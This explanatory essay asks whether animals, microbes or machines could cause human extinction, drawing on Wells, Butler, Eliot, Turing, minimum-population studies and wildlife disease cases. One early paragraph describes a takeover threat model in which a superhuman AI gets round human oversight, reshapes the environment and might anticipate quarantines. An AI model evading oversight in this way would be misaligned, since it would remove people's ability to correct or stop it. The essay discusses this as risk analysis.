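# Could something non-human bring about human extinction, and why is the possibility easy to overlook?

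## What would it mean for something non-human to end the human species?

Human extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the survivors cannot keep the species going. Much of the writing on it deals with asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and climate change. A smaller part deals with non-human agents, meaning animals, microbes, artificial organisms or machines that do harm by their own activity, without a person directing each step. One argument for taking these agents seriously is that humanity's survival so far is a poor guide to the risk, because people can now alter living things and build machines in ways that no earlier generation could, and may produce an agent that nature never did. Many people nonetheless think the idea belongs in fiction. Assessing the argument requires a clear idea of what counts as extinction, because a disaster could be worse than any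 in recorded history and still fall far short of it.

### Extinction and lesser disasters

Human extinction would be hard to cause. According to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone in all the environments where people live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. A disease could meet these conditions without killing anyone directly if it made nearly everybody infertile.

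The collapse of civilisation is different from human extinction. In an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez defines collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems failing at once for more than six months. These systems are industrial farming, water supply, power, transport, telecommunications and working government. Billions might die, but people lived without these systems for most of their history, and Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, many of whom could keep growing their own food.

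"Existential risk" is a wider term than extinction, and writers use it in more than one way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers both the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, calls these "extinction risk" and "stagnation risk". If machines kept people alive but powerless for ever, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* uses "existential risk" more narrowly, only for outcomes that would result in human extinction, and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that would seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. That second term has no agreed threshold either. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal of 10 million deaths and another of a tenth of the world's population, or about 820 million people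 today. Readers can therefore infer little about the probability of one of these outcomes from the probability of another.

### What counts as a non-human agent

Some non-human agents have no aims and do harm by multiplying. The bacterium that causes plague is one such self-spreading agent. It grows where there is warmth and nourishment, and the death of its host is a by-product. Mirror bacteria would be another example. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life.

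A goal-directed agent chooses actions to bring about some result. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the case that researchers discuss most, in which an AI system with superhuman planning ability treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets round it, and then alters the environment on a large scale for some purpose of its own. People die because the system is indifferent to them. Such a system could also release a microbe, which has no goals, but the distinction still matters for defence because a capable machine, unlike a germ, might foresee a quarantine.

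Asteroids and volcanoes fall outside the definition because they neither multiply nor choose. So do weapons that people fire, since a missile goes where somebody sent it and is then spent. ÓhÉigeartaigh sorts the dangers differently, into those broadly unrelated to human activity and those that people cause or are closely linked to. Under that scheme, even a natural pandemic belongs in the second group, because contact between people, and between people and their surroundings, does so much to spread it. Both classifications are reasonable, but ÓhÉigeartaigh's is based on where a danger comes from, while the idea of a non-human agent is based on what keeps the danger going once it has begun.

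Extinction involving AI could have a human or a non-human cause. If an army uses AI to fight a more destructive war, the war is still a human act. Loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, would count as a non-human cause. Hostile beings from other worlds, whom Torres mentions as a possible result of broadcasting signals into space, would also qualify as goal-directed agents, but nobody has found evidence that any exist.

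### Agents, tools and bacteria

Torres uses the word "agent" more strictly. *Agential Risks* defines an agent as anything that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of, and a tool as any technology that an agent could use for its ends. A technological disaster requires both, because "a tool without an agent isn't going to destroy the world." Torres illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. One is full of technologies that could wipe out a species, but its inhabitants almost never resort to violence. The other has only one such technology but a warlike population, and it is the more dangerous of the two.

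The distinction between tools and agents works well for AI. A narrow system that people use for their own purposes is a tool. Torres argues that once a system reaches human-level intelligence, it makes its own decisions to pursue its own goals. It is then an agent, and might itself use tools such as a biology laboratory or a nuclear warning system. The change may not come exactly at human level, since a system might pursue a goal persistently while remaining worse than people at most things, but an AI could still go from being a tool to being an agent.

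A bacterium is harder to classify. It doesn't make choices, so it isn't an agent by this definition. A wild bacterium isn't a technology, so it isn't a tool either, and Torres puts natural pandemics in a separate class of risks from nature, along with asteroids. A bacterium engineered for a purpose begins as a tool, but after it escapes it keeps multiplying without anyone using it, and would do so even if everyone who had ever had a use for it were dead. A laboratory escape would fit under Torres's heading for accidents, "agential error", but the error explains only the release. The word "agent" in "non-human agent" therefore has the same broad sense as in "infectious agent", a thing that produces an effect, whether or not it chooses to.

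### Is the maker the real cause?

Someone may object that extinction by an engineered organism or a machine would only be an indirect way for humanity to kill itself, since people designed it and built or released it. The literature's vocabulary leans this way, usually classifying AI and engineered microbes as dangers of human origin.

The objection confuses who is responsible with what does the killing. If sailors bring rats to an island and the rats eat the eggs of the last ground-nesting birds, the sailors are to blame, but the rats still destroyed the birds. Torres similarly counts programmers who deliberately build a hostile superintelligence as dangerous agents, but considers the machine, not the programmers, the "proximate agential cause" of the catastrophe.

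Distinguishing between people and the things they make as causes of extinction matters for prevention. A nuclear strike can be prevented at any point before launch by stopping or dissuading the people who would launch it. Once a self-spreading organism has been released, its maker's regret or arrest makes no difference. With an AI system, the chance to prevent harm this way ends when people can no longer shut the system down. Also, if indirect human involvement were enough to make a cause human, a natural plague that travels by ship and aeroplane would be a human cause, as would almost every other disease.

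The objection is right about prevention. Before a non-human agent exists, people make every decision that matters, so laws and habits of caution have to work on people. Some cases are borderline, such as a weapon that picks its own targets after a soldier switches it on. The more it does that nobody directed and nobody can stop, the more it counts as a non-human agent.

### The arithmetic of survival

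About 8.2 billion people are alive. An agent that killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave about 820,000, enough to fill a large city. Adding another nine to the percentage would leave a tenth as many survivors.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

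A germ that infected everyone on Earth and killed 99 in every 100 would still leave more people than now live in Britain or France. How close to zero the population must fall for extinction depends on the minimum viable population, the smallest group that can be expected to last. RAND, an American policy research organisation, has examined AI against the same demanding standard of extinction.

### How few could start again?

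Published estimates of how many people the species would need to survive range from under a hundred to tens of thousands. Several of the best-known estimates come from studies of crews for interstellar voyages, which would also be small, closed populations.

In *Computing the minimal crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) simulated 6,300-year space voyages, running each crew size a hundred times. They allowed no inbreeding, limited births to ages 32 to 40, adjusted the number of children each year to the room on board, and killed 30 per cent of the crew in year 2500. About half the voyages succeeded with 25 men and 25 women, and all of them did with 98 people. The anthropologists John Moore and Cameron Smith had earlier estimated the minimum crew at 150 to 180 and 14,000 to 44,000 respectively.

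Much of that gap comes from what each researcher counted as success. *HERITAGE* (Marin, 2017) explains that Smith wanted a crew that would still be healthy after 150 years, and he tried to preserve as much genetic variety as possible. For bare survival, he gave Live Science a far lower figure, saying that populations in the low hundreds can probably last for many centuries. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because their program left out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift (the random loss of gene variants from one generation to the next). Conservationists have long used two numbers because they also have different goals. The "50/500 rule", which The Conversation describes, requires 50 breeding individuals to avoid the ill effects of inbreeding and 500 to keep the ability to evolve.

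The figures of 50 and 500 are effective population sizes, which are usually smaller than head counts. Effective size is the number of breeders in an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. When the numbers of men and women differ, it is 4 × men × women ÷ (men + women). For example, 10 men and 90 women have an effective size of 36. Close kinship and very uneven family sizes lower the figure further.

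Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, shows how strongly the answer depends on the standard one sets. In the simplest model, inbreeding after G generations in a population of effective size N is

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^G

where F is the chance that a person inherits two copies of the same ancestral gene. For the child of first cousins, F is 6.25 per cent. Holding it to 5 per cent over 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years, takes about 390 effective breeders. Holding it to 1 per cent takes about 1,990. Turyshev treats neither as a safety threshold and concludes that "no universal founding number follows".

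Models of the Neanderthals' disappearance disagree just as widely. *Living on the edge* counts a population as extinct once it drops below 5,000. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, inbreeding and chance put a population at risk only when it starts with 50 members.

Births matter at least as much as genes. When Marin and Beluffi simulated a crew of 14,000 with a fixed allowance averaging two children per woman, the crew died out after about 1,300 years, because two births did not make up for the people who were infertile or died young. Even the usual replacement figure of 2.1 children per woman may be too low for a small group, where chance differences in family size do not average out. Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* that the figure ignores these differences.

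Survivors of a disaster would not have been chosen for being young and unrelated, and no one would plan their marriages. *World ships* (2020), another study of interstellar travel, warns that even with careful planning, the smallest workable groups are precarious for some generations. However, a population that falls below the minimum can still survive. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago and have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but now number roughly 10 million.

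An agent would have to kill all but one person in every 186,000 if the highest of these estimates, 44,000, is right, and all but one in 84 million if the lowest, 98, is right. Rodriguez's own estimate of the minimum is 100 to 1,000, but she thinks extinction becomes more likely than not well above that, somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors, because small groups have trouble growing food and a drought or an epidemic can wipe them out. She offers this as a rough first estimate, and some parts rest on about an hour's research.

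She is optimistic mainly because survivors would be scattered. If 820,000 people lived in 820 separate groups of 1,000, and each group independently had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is about 1 in 3,800. If the same people lived in 82 groups of 10,000, with the same odds for each group, the chance would rise to 44 per cent.

Rodriguez's calculations depend on the assumption that each group of survivors lives or dies independently of the others, and she says they understate the danger if the groups' fates are linked. The assumption is fair for droughts and storms, which strike one region at a time, and for a germ that needs human carriers, since survivors would travel little. It is much less safe for a microbe that persists in soil or in other animals wherever people settle, and it fails for a machine that searches for the remaining survivors.

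## Who first argued that another creature or a machine might replace us?

The ideas that another creature or a machine might replace us both appeared in print within a few decades of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, argued in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper there, that people were building their own successors. In 1894 H. G. Wells named three kinds of animal and a disease that might wipe out humanity in *The Extinction Of Man*. People were already discussing the general question before either man wrote about it, since Butler said he had often heard them debate what sort of creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth. Wells's version is easier to check because he based it on fossils and living animals.

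### The argument from fossils

Wells studied biology under T. H. Huxley, a leading defender of Darwin's theory, and wrote a textbook on the subject, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Wells, H G*. His essay came out in the *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London newspaper, on 25 September 1894, a few months before *The Time Machine*.

Wells begins by arguing that the "excessive egotism of the human animal" makes our own extinction seem incredible to us, and that an armoured fish in some ancient sea might have felt just as safe. Vanity doesn't make the belief false, so he turns to geology for evidence. The great reptiles, the rhinoceros-like titanotheres of North America and the sabre-toothed cats of South America all looked secure before they disappeared. From these cases he concludes that a dominant species never gives way to its own descendants, and that its usual successor is some obscure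 animal whose rise also wipes out most of the dominant species' relatives. By the end of the essay he goes further, claiming that for every dominant animal the hour of complete supremacy has been "the eve of its entire overthrow".

The dinosaurs are Wells's most famous example, but they fit his argument badly. He describes them dying out as mammals emerged from obscurity, but mammals had already lived beside dinosaurs for some 150 million years without displacing them. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had struck the Earth 66 million years ago, and most geologists now think the impact was the main cause of the extinction. Mammals grew large afterwards, when the big reptiles were already gone. The rule about descendants is also only half right. *Tyrannosaurus* left none, but birds descend from other, smaller dinosaurs and have about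 11,000 living species, more than mammals do.

South America offered Wells a better example than he realised. He thought some of its giant mammals had died out without facing any serious rival, perhaps because of disease, famine or the inefficiency that comes from too easy a life. The last of them, however, died out roughly 12,000 years ago, not long after humans reached the continent. Researchers still argue about how much of this was due to hunting and how much to a changing climate.

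The more serious fault is that Wells chose his cases only from dominant animals that had already fallen. Sharks have been among the chief hunters of the sea for hundreds of millions of years, and ants, which Wells himself feared, have been abundant on land for tens of millions. "Eve" is also an odd word for the time involved. Dinosaurs were the dominant large land animals for about 135 million years, so a prediction of their imminent overthrow, made at a random moment in that period, would have been early by about 67 million years on average. Wells's fossils support the smaller claim that dominance exempts no species from extinction, but they give no reason to expect human extinction soon.

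### Crabs and octopuses

Wells next argues that people control less of the world than they suppose. Their control stops at the low-water mark, and the sea might produce a competitor.

His first candidate is a giant crab. Some tropical crabs already live on land, and he believed that a fossil called *Paradoxides* proved that such creatures could grow to six feet. A crab that size could hunt ashore like a tiger and then retreat into the sea. *Paradoxides* was in fact a trilobite, only a distant relative of crabs, and the largest known trilobite is about 70 centimetres long.

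Weight is the greater difficulty. When an animal grows equally in every direction, its weight rises with the cube of its length, but the strength of its legs rises only with the square, because it depends on their cross-section. The coconut crab, the heaviest arthropod now living on land, has a body about 40 centimetres long and weighs about 4 kilograms. Enlarged to six feet, it would weigh about 360 kilograms, and each square centimetre of leg would carry four and a half times the load. It would also have to shed its shell to grow, and lie soft under its own weight until the new one hardened. The limit is not absolute, since *Arthropleura*, a relative of the millipedes, grew to more than two metres on land over 300 million years ago, but it lay close to the ground and had dozens of legs to support it.

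Wells tells a short comic story about octopuses. Somebody catches a new species off Kent, and a Professor Gargoyle explains it away as a large variety of a tropical one. Bathers and boatmen begin to die, and within several decades the octopuses are walking up the beaches to eat holidaymakers. Wells points out that the Colorado beetle had recently abandoned its old food plants for the potato, and he was right that animals can change their diet quickly. But no animal could evolve lungs and a supporting skeleton in a human lifetime. Cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, have existed for about 500 million years without colonising even fresh water.

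Wells also thought that people could not seriously reduce the numbers of any reasonably intelligent sea animal. That soon stopped being true, as twentieth-century whalers killed more than 99 per cent of the blue whales around Antarctica.

### Ants without their enemies

The ants are Wells's strongest example. He starts with the "migratory ants of Central Africa", now called driver ants, which hunt in huge columns. On the march, he says, they clear out whole villages and eat every living creature they can catch. He then asks why they have not spread further.

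Something must be holding the ants back, and Wells supposed it was their "natural checks, of ant-eating birds, or what not". A natural check is a predator, parasite, competitor, barrier or shortage that keeps a population from growing without limit. European settlers disturb the balance of life wherever they go, and might unknowingly kill off the animals that eat the ants or remove some other check. Wells could not see how anyone would stop the ants once they began to spread in earnest.

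The giant crab has to evolve a new body before it can threaten anyone, which would take millions of years and give people every chance to notice. The ants are already dangerous and need little or no change. An ordinary human act that nobody connects with ants, such as shooting birds or clearing land, releases them, so the delay is perhaps only a few decades. The role of human power is also different. Against the crab, it was a defence that might be too weak, but here the settlers' own power starts the disaster, since a weaker people would have left the ants where they were.

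Wells had much of the natural history wrong. A healthy adult can walk away from a column of driver ants, and villagers often tolerate a visit because the ants rid their houses of vermin. Most of the birds that follow the columns eat the insects fleeing the ants, and seldom the ants themselves, so shooting the birds would barely help the ants. The queens have no wings, and a new colony forms when half of an old one walks away, so wide rivers hinder the ants' spread and oceans stop it.

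Ships carried the Argentine ant and the red imported fire ant to new continents without most of their natural enemies, and the fire ant has survived decades of poisoning campaigns in the southern United States. Wells was right that people can introduce an ant by accident and then fail to get rid of it, but he overestimated the harm, since tens of millions of Americans live among fire ants. He also moves too quickly from emptied villages to "a world devoured by ants", because a tropical ant would not threaten people in places as cold as Greenland.

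In the story, people can destroy the ants' enemies but are helpless against the ants. This is possible because wiping out a predator takes only guns or ploughs, while controlling an insect takes detailed knowledge of how it lives. The argument that human power is itself a source of danger depends on which of these two abilities grows faster.

Wells's last candidate is a new disease, which people might again cause without knowing it. He writes that bacteria are still adapting to new conditions, and that people may be "quite unwittingly evolving" a plague that kills everyone, whereas earlier plagues killed ten, twenty or thirty per cent. He was writing three months after Alexandre Yersin identified the plague bacterium in Hong Kong. Biologists now accept that human habits steer the evolution of germs, and the standard example is antibiotic resistance. But Wells doesn't explain how a plague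 could kill everyone rather than thirty per cent, and says only that it might "for all we know".

He called the octopus a remote possibility and offered all four candidates only as suggestions, enough to unsettle people who expected their daily routines to continue for ever. He also complained that any London reviewer would call a story on this theme impossible. Psychologists have since tried to explain that reaction.

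### Machines as successors

People worried about machines that make machines before Butler wrote his letter. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of the idea, traces the worry to Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator finds "machines making machines" awful to think about. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by imagining boats that could breed. Butler went further and asked what this would mean for people.

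Butler begins by observing that machines had changed far faster than any plant or animal, from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. People keep and improve the useful ones, so usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes living things. People also keep increasing machines' power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would do for machines what intellect had done for humanity. He predicted that, over the ages, people would become the inferior race.

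Butler did not expect the machines to kill anybody. He thought people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live more comfortably than before. The machines would treat people well because they would need people to fuel them, repair them and build new machines. This would be subjection rather than extinction, and the good treatment would last only as long as the need did. Butler saw that machines already helped to make other machines and that their owners had every reason to take this further, although he thought fully independent reproduction was remote. The comparison with horses is also discouraging, because the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the 1910s to about 3 million by 1960, after engines had taken over their work.

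Butler ends the letter by demanding that people destroy every machine at once. He adds that if they find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, commentators still disagree about whether he was supporting Darwin's theory or criticising it, and in 1865 he published a second letter that treated machines as extra limbs that had improved the human race. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) returned to the threat and argued that a machine need not be able to copy itself alone. Many plants cannot reproduce without bees, and a society of different machines might likewise reproduce collectively. Butler observed that other machines had already helped to produce nearly every machine in existence.

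George Eliot challenged Butler's reassuring argument that machines depend on people. In her "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator's cheerful friend Trost repeats the argument, saying, "When we cease, they cease." The narrator replies that better machines need less looking after and might eventually find their own fuel, repair themselves and reproduce, whether by design or as a result that nobody foresaw. Natural selection would then drive out people, most of whom would already have grown feeble from having nothing to do. The machines would feel no hatred, because they would not be conscious, and busy activity would continue on the planet with nobody there to experience it.

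Eliot's version does end in extinction. Butler believed she had "cribbed" it from *Erewhon*, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* considers it perfectly possible that she had the idea independently, since she read *On the Origin of Species* within days of its publication and later became a friend of Darwin's. The economist Alfred Marshall had also imagined self-copying machines that evolve, in a talk at Cambridge in about 1867 that was not published until 1994. Eliot's narrator does not claim to believe his own argument. He says that nobody really holds such views, and that they differ from real belief as walking on one's head for show differs from running away from an explosion.

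The mathematician Alan Turing took up the theme in talks in 1951. In one, he cited *Erewhon* and predicted that machines would at some stage take control. In a BBC broadcast that year, he compared this with being overtaken by the pig or the rat. He said people had stopped worrying about that because neither animal was getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

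In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would soon far surpass human intelligence. James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. According to Barrat, Good suspected in a 1998 biographical note that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction".

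### The rival nobody notices and the rival everybody wants

Wells's animals come from outside human affairs, and their main advantage is surprise, because nobody is watching for them. Once people noticed them, everyone would be on the same side, since nobody would lose their livelihood if every giant octopus were killed. Butler's machines develop in full view, and people improve them because they are useful. By the time anyone wants to get rid of them, too many people rely on them.

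Machines that need people have a reason to keep them alive, which reassured both Butler and Trost. But people cannot easily switch off machines they depend on, as Butler feared. The dangerous case is the one Eliot described, in which people still depend on machines that no longer need them.

The machines in these arguments also differ. Eliot's have no wishes and take over by multiplying, much as Wells's ants would. Turing and Good were thinking of machines that reason, which could be dangerous without reproducing. Good added that such a machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

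Biologists can test Wells's candidates against animals that exist or once did. The fossil record has no example of a species displaced by its own tools, so the Victorian case for machines rests on analogy and on the practical condition that machines could fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help, and no machines yet do all three.

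## Has an animal or a disease ever wiped out a species, and could one wipe out ours?

Wells was right that animals and diseases can destroy whole species. Animals that people carried to new places have done so many times, and diseases more rarely. Most of the species lost lived on islands or in other small ranges, so their extinctions alone are weak evidence about the risk to a species of 8.2 billion that lives on every continent. How they died out is more useful, because it shows what conditions allow an animal or a germ to kill the last members of a species.

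### The rats of Christmas Island

Christmas Island, which covers 135 square kilometres in the eastern Indian Ocean, was uninhabited until the late nineteenth century, when people came to mine phosphate. In 1887 the first collectors described its two native rat species, Maclear's rat and the bulldog rat, as abundant. In 1899 the steamship *Hindustan* apparently brought black rats, and by 1908 both native species were extinct. Shortly before the extinctions, people had seen sick Maclear's rats crawling along the footpaths. The parasitologist H. E. Durham suspected a trypanosome, a single-celled blood parasite, which fleas on the black rats might have brought ashore.

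A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues tested 21 museum skins for the parasite's DNA (*Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, 2008). Eighteen dated from after the black rats arrived, and six of these contained trypanosome DNA. In five of the six, it matched *Trypanosoma lewisi*, a common parasite that most black rats survive. The three skins from before 1899 contained none. The team also ruled out interbreeding as the cause of the native rats' disappearance, since the animals that Durham took for hybrids were genetically ordinary black rats.

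The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. Only two of the six infected animals were native rats, and a second laboratory confirmed the infection in just one of them. Both were Maclear's rats, but all three skins from before the black rats arrived came from bulldog rats, because the team had no Maclear's rat samples that old. The before-and-after comparison is therefore between two different species. A later review, *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024), does not mention this problem but does raise another, that nobody can now infect a native rat to see whether the parasite would have killed it.

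The black rats might instead have wiped out the native rats by eating them or their food. Wyatt and colleagues reply that black rats have lived alongside another rat species on eight of the Marshall Islands, in some cases probably for centuries. Christmas Island's native shrew, which would not have caught a rat parasite, was also still alive in 1985. Disease remains the best explanation, and two members of the team later wrote in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* that no other study had met the standard for blaming a mammal's extinction mainly on disease.

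### A fungus that kills frogs

Amphibians have suffered far more. In December 1996 the biologist Karen Lips returned to a protected forest in Central America where the habitat was intact and the weather ideal for frogs. Many of the animals her team caught died in their hands, as she recalls in *Witnessing extinction in real time*. The cause was a chytrid fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which grows in amphibians' skin. Frogs absorb water and salts through their skin, so a heavy infection upsets the salt balance in their blood until the heart stops. The fungus came from Asia, and the trade in live amphibians helped to spread it.

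Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, estimated that the fungal disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5 per cent of all known amphibian species. They listed 90 of these as extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 as having lost more than 90 per cent of their numbers. Declines peaked in the 1980s, at least a decade before anyone identified the fungus. Of the 292 surviving species whose recent trend was known, 60 showed some sign of recovery.

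Other amphibian researchers could not reproduce this list. The original study had graded the evidence for each species, from expert opinion alone up to surveys before and after the decline. When Lambert and Womack (2020) and their co-authors tried to rebuild the grades from the published table, more than half of the grades changed, and many fell to expert opinion alone. Even in the original grading, only 23 species had good surveys from before and after, and the critics could not clearly confirm the grade for more than three-quarters of those.

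Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied in *Response to Comment* that the table held only part of their evidence, which came from 454 references and from specialists who knew the animals. They also defended using old papers that attributed declines to other causes. For example, a 1989 study linked the decline of Australia's corroboree frogs to a drought, but later research implicated the fungus.

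The reply explains why the table is incomplete, but outsiders still can't use it to check the judgements, so 501 is best read as an informed estimate. Even the critics accept that the fungus has seriously harmed amphibians. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats*, which reports a global assessment completed in 2022, cites several studies indicating that the fungus is the most likely cause of many declines that biologists could not explain in 2004.

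Most infected species have nevertheless survived. According to *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus*, researchers have found the fungus in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species sampled, about fifteen times the number it may have wiped out. Species with small ranges and those in constantly wet places fared worst. A species that lives across many climates probably has some populations in places too dry or too warm for the fungus.

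### A snake on Guam

The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam shortly after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. Guam's native birds had evolved without a predator like it, and over the next four decades most of the forest species vanished from the island. Biologists at first suspected pesticides or disease, but in the 1980s the ecologist Julie Savidge showed that the birds had disappeared from each part of Guam as the snake spread into it. The Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, is extinct. The Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher survive only because zoos bred them from some of the last wild birds.

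A predator that depends on one kind of prey usually starves before it has caught the last of it. The snakes on Guam could also eat lizards and rats, so they stayed numerous as the birds became rare. A snake living mainly on lizards would still raid any nest it found.

No predator threatens humans with extinction. Mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal does, through the diseases they carry. Malaria alone now kills roughly 600,000 people a year, or about one in every 14,000. Large carnivores kill far fewer, and people have exterminated them across much of their former range.

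### How common are such extinctions?

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a count in which infectious disease contributed to 31 of the 833 known extinctions between 1500 and 2008, or 3.7 per cent. McCallum and colleagues think the true share is higher, because a parasite leaves little trace once its host has gone and often strikes alongside more obvious causes such as habitat loss. If the list of 90 lost amphibians is even roughly right, it would more than double the number of extinctions linked to disease.

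In 2023 IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses the world's wildlife and ecosystems, concluded that invasive species had contributed to 60 per cent of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16 per cent. Invasive species include predators, plants and introduced diseases, so these figures overlap with the 3.7 per cent. About 90 per cent of the extinctions that IPBES attributed mainly to invasive species happened on islands.

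These percentages cover only species that died out. The chance that a newcomer will destroy any particular species it meets is much lower, because most introduced plants and animals do little harm or fail to establish themselves.

### Why a disease usually dies out first

A germ that kills its hosts also destroys the places where it can live. *Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (Francisco de Castro and Benjamin Bolker, 2005) explains that in the simplest mathematical models, a parasite with only one host species always disappears before the host does.

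Suppose that 1,000 rats share an island and that a new disease kills every rat it infects. At the start, each sick rat infects three others before it dies. Suppose also that the rats mix at random and meet less often as their numbers fall. When S healthy rats remain, each sick rat infects

3 × S ÷ 1,000

others. With 500 healthy rats left the figure is 1.5, and the epidemic is still growing. With 333 left it is one. Below that, each sick rat infects fewer than one other on average, and the epidemic shrinks. The number 333 is the host-density threshold for this disease on this island.

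Rats that are already sick go on infecting others for a while, so the healthy population falls well below 333 before the last case. The share that never catches the disease, s, is the solution of

s = e^(−3(1 − s))

which is about 0.06. Some 60 rats therefore escape a disease that is fatal every time, without any resistance to it, because the sick rats die before reaching them.

### When a disease does not die out first

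The calculation assumes that the disease has no other host. If a second species carries it without much harm, that species is a reservoir host and can keep infecting the vulnerable species however rare it becomes. If black rats gave each of the 60 survivors a one in five chance of catching the disease every year, and there were no births, about six would be left after ten years and probably none after 25. Black rats could have been the reservoir on Christmas Island, and tolerant frogs and tadpoles are reservoirs for the chytrid fungus. In 2006, Hamish McCallum and Menna Jones wrote in *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* that they knew of no germ confined to a single host species that had driven that species entirely to extinction.

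A pathogen's ability to survive outside its host has a similar effect. White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease, has wiped out local populations of several North American bats since 2006. The fungus persists in the caves where the bats hibernate, so it can infect them just as easily when only a few are left. European bats have lived with the same fungus for millennia, so its persistence in caves is not enough on its own to wipe out a population.

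More simply, bad luck can wipe out a small population. The 60 rats might all be on the same side of the island when a storm hits that side. The last known members of the Polynesian land snail species *Partula turgida* died of a parasite in a single colony at London Zoo, after the species had disappeared from the wild for other reasons. De Castro and Bolker found that field studies of extinction by disease mention small population size and reservoirs more often than any other factor.

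The threshold also disappears if each animal's contacts do not fall as the population shrinks. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) note that an epidemic can then drive its host extinct even in a simple model. On the imaginary island, if each sick rat kept meeting as many living rats as before, however few remained, all 1,000 would die. Sexually transmitted diseases come close to this pattern because animals seek out mates even when mates are scarce. Tasmanian devils suffer from a contagious cancer that spreads when they bite each other, often during mating, and biologists feared it would wipe them out. The devils have survived so far, and McCallum and colleagues report rapid evolution in genes linked to resistance.

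Large numbers protect a species less than they seem to. Roughly four billion American chestnuts grew in the eastern United States when a fungus from Asia appeared in New York in 1904. Within about fifty years, the fungus had killed almost every mature tree. Oaks carry the fungus without dying of it. The chestnut survives mainly as shoots from old roots, and the blight kills most of these shoots before they can produce seed.

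Australia's rabbits fared better. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, and a population of several hundred million fell by more than three-quarters in about two years. The survivors' offspring were more resistant. The virus also became milder, because a rabbit that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus and pass it on. Germs become milder only when killing the host quickly reduces their chances to spread, though many people have concluded from cases like this that they always do. The death of a rare frog barely limits the spread of the chytrid fungus, which has plenty of other hosts, and Scheele and colleagues list its lasting virulence among the reasons for the damage it has done.

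### Did modern humans exterminate the Neanderthals?

Neanderthals, another kind of human, lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. They died out about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans' spread across Europe. If modern humans were responsible, a human species has already died out because of a rival at least as clever as itself.

The main evidence that modern humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction is that Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans arrived. Neanderthals had survived earlier cold periods, so climate does not easily explain why they didn't survive this one. Modern humans hunted many of the same animals and may have had larger groups and wider trade networks. Archaeologists have found almost no evidence that the two groups killed each other, although one Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a rib wound that a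 thrown spear could have caused. Modern humans might also have brought diseases from Africa, much as black rats brought disease to Christmas Island, but nobody has found direct evidence of this.

Other researchers think the Neanderthals' small numbers could explain their extinction, even without a rival. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* concluded that they would have been at considerable risk of extinction even if they had been as capable as modern humans and had faced no competitors. *Living on the edge* found that a fall of less than 3 per cent in young women's fertility would have been enough to end the population within 10,000 years. DNA from a Neanderthal in southern France suggests that his group had been cut off from other Neanderthals for some 50,000 years, even though some lived nearby.

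The Neanderthals could have died out because there were so few of them, but they had probably been few for a very long time, so it would be a coincidence if they had died out for that reason alone just as modern humans arrived. Competition could have added to the problem, because a population that was barely replacing itself could disappear if its neighbours took a little of its food and some of its best land. In a survey of palaeoanthropologists that Krist Vaesen and colleagues published in 2021, most respondents thought the Neanderthals' small and scattered population was the main cause, but many saw competition as a contributing factor.

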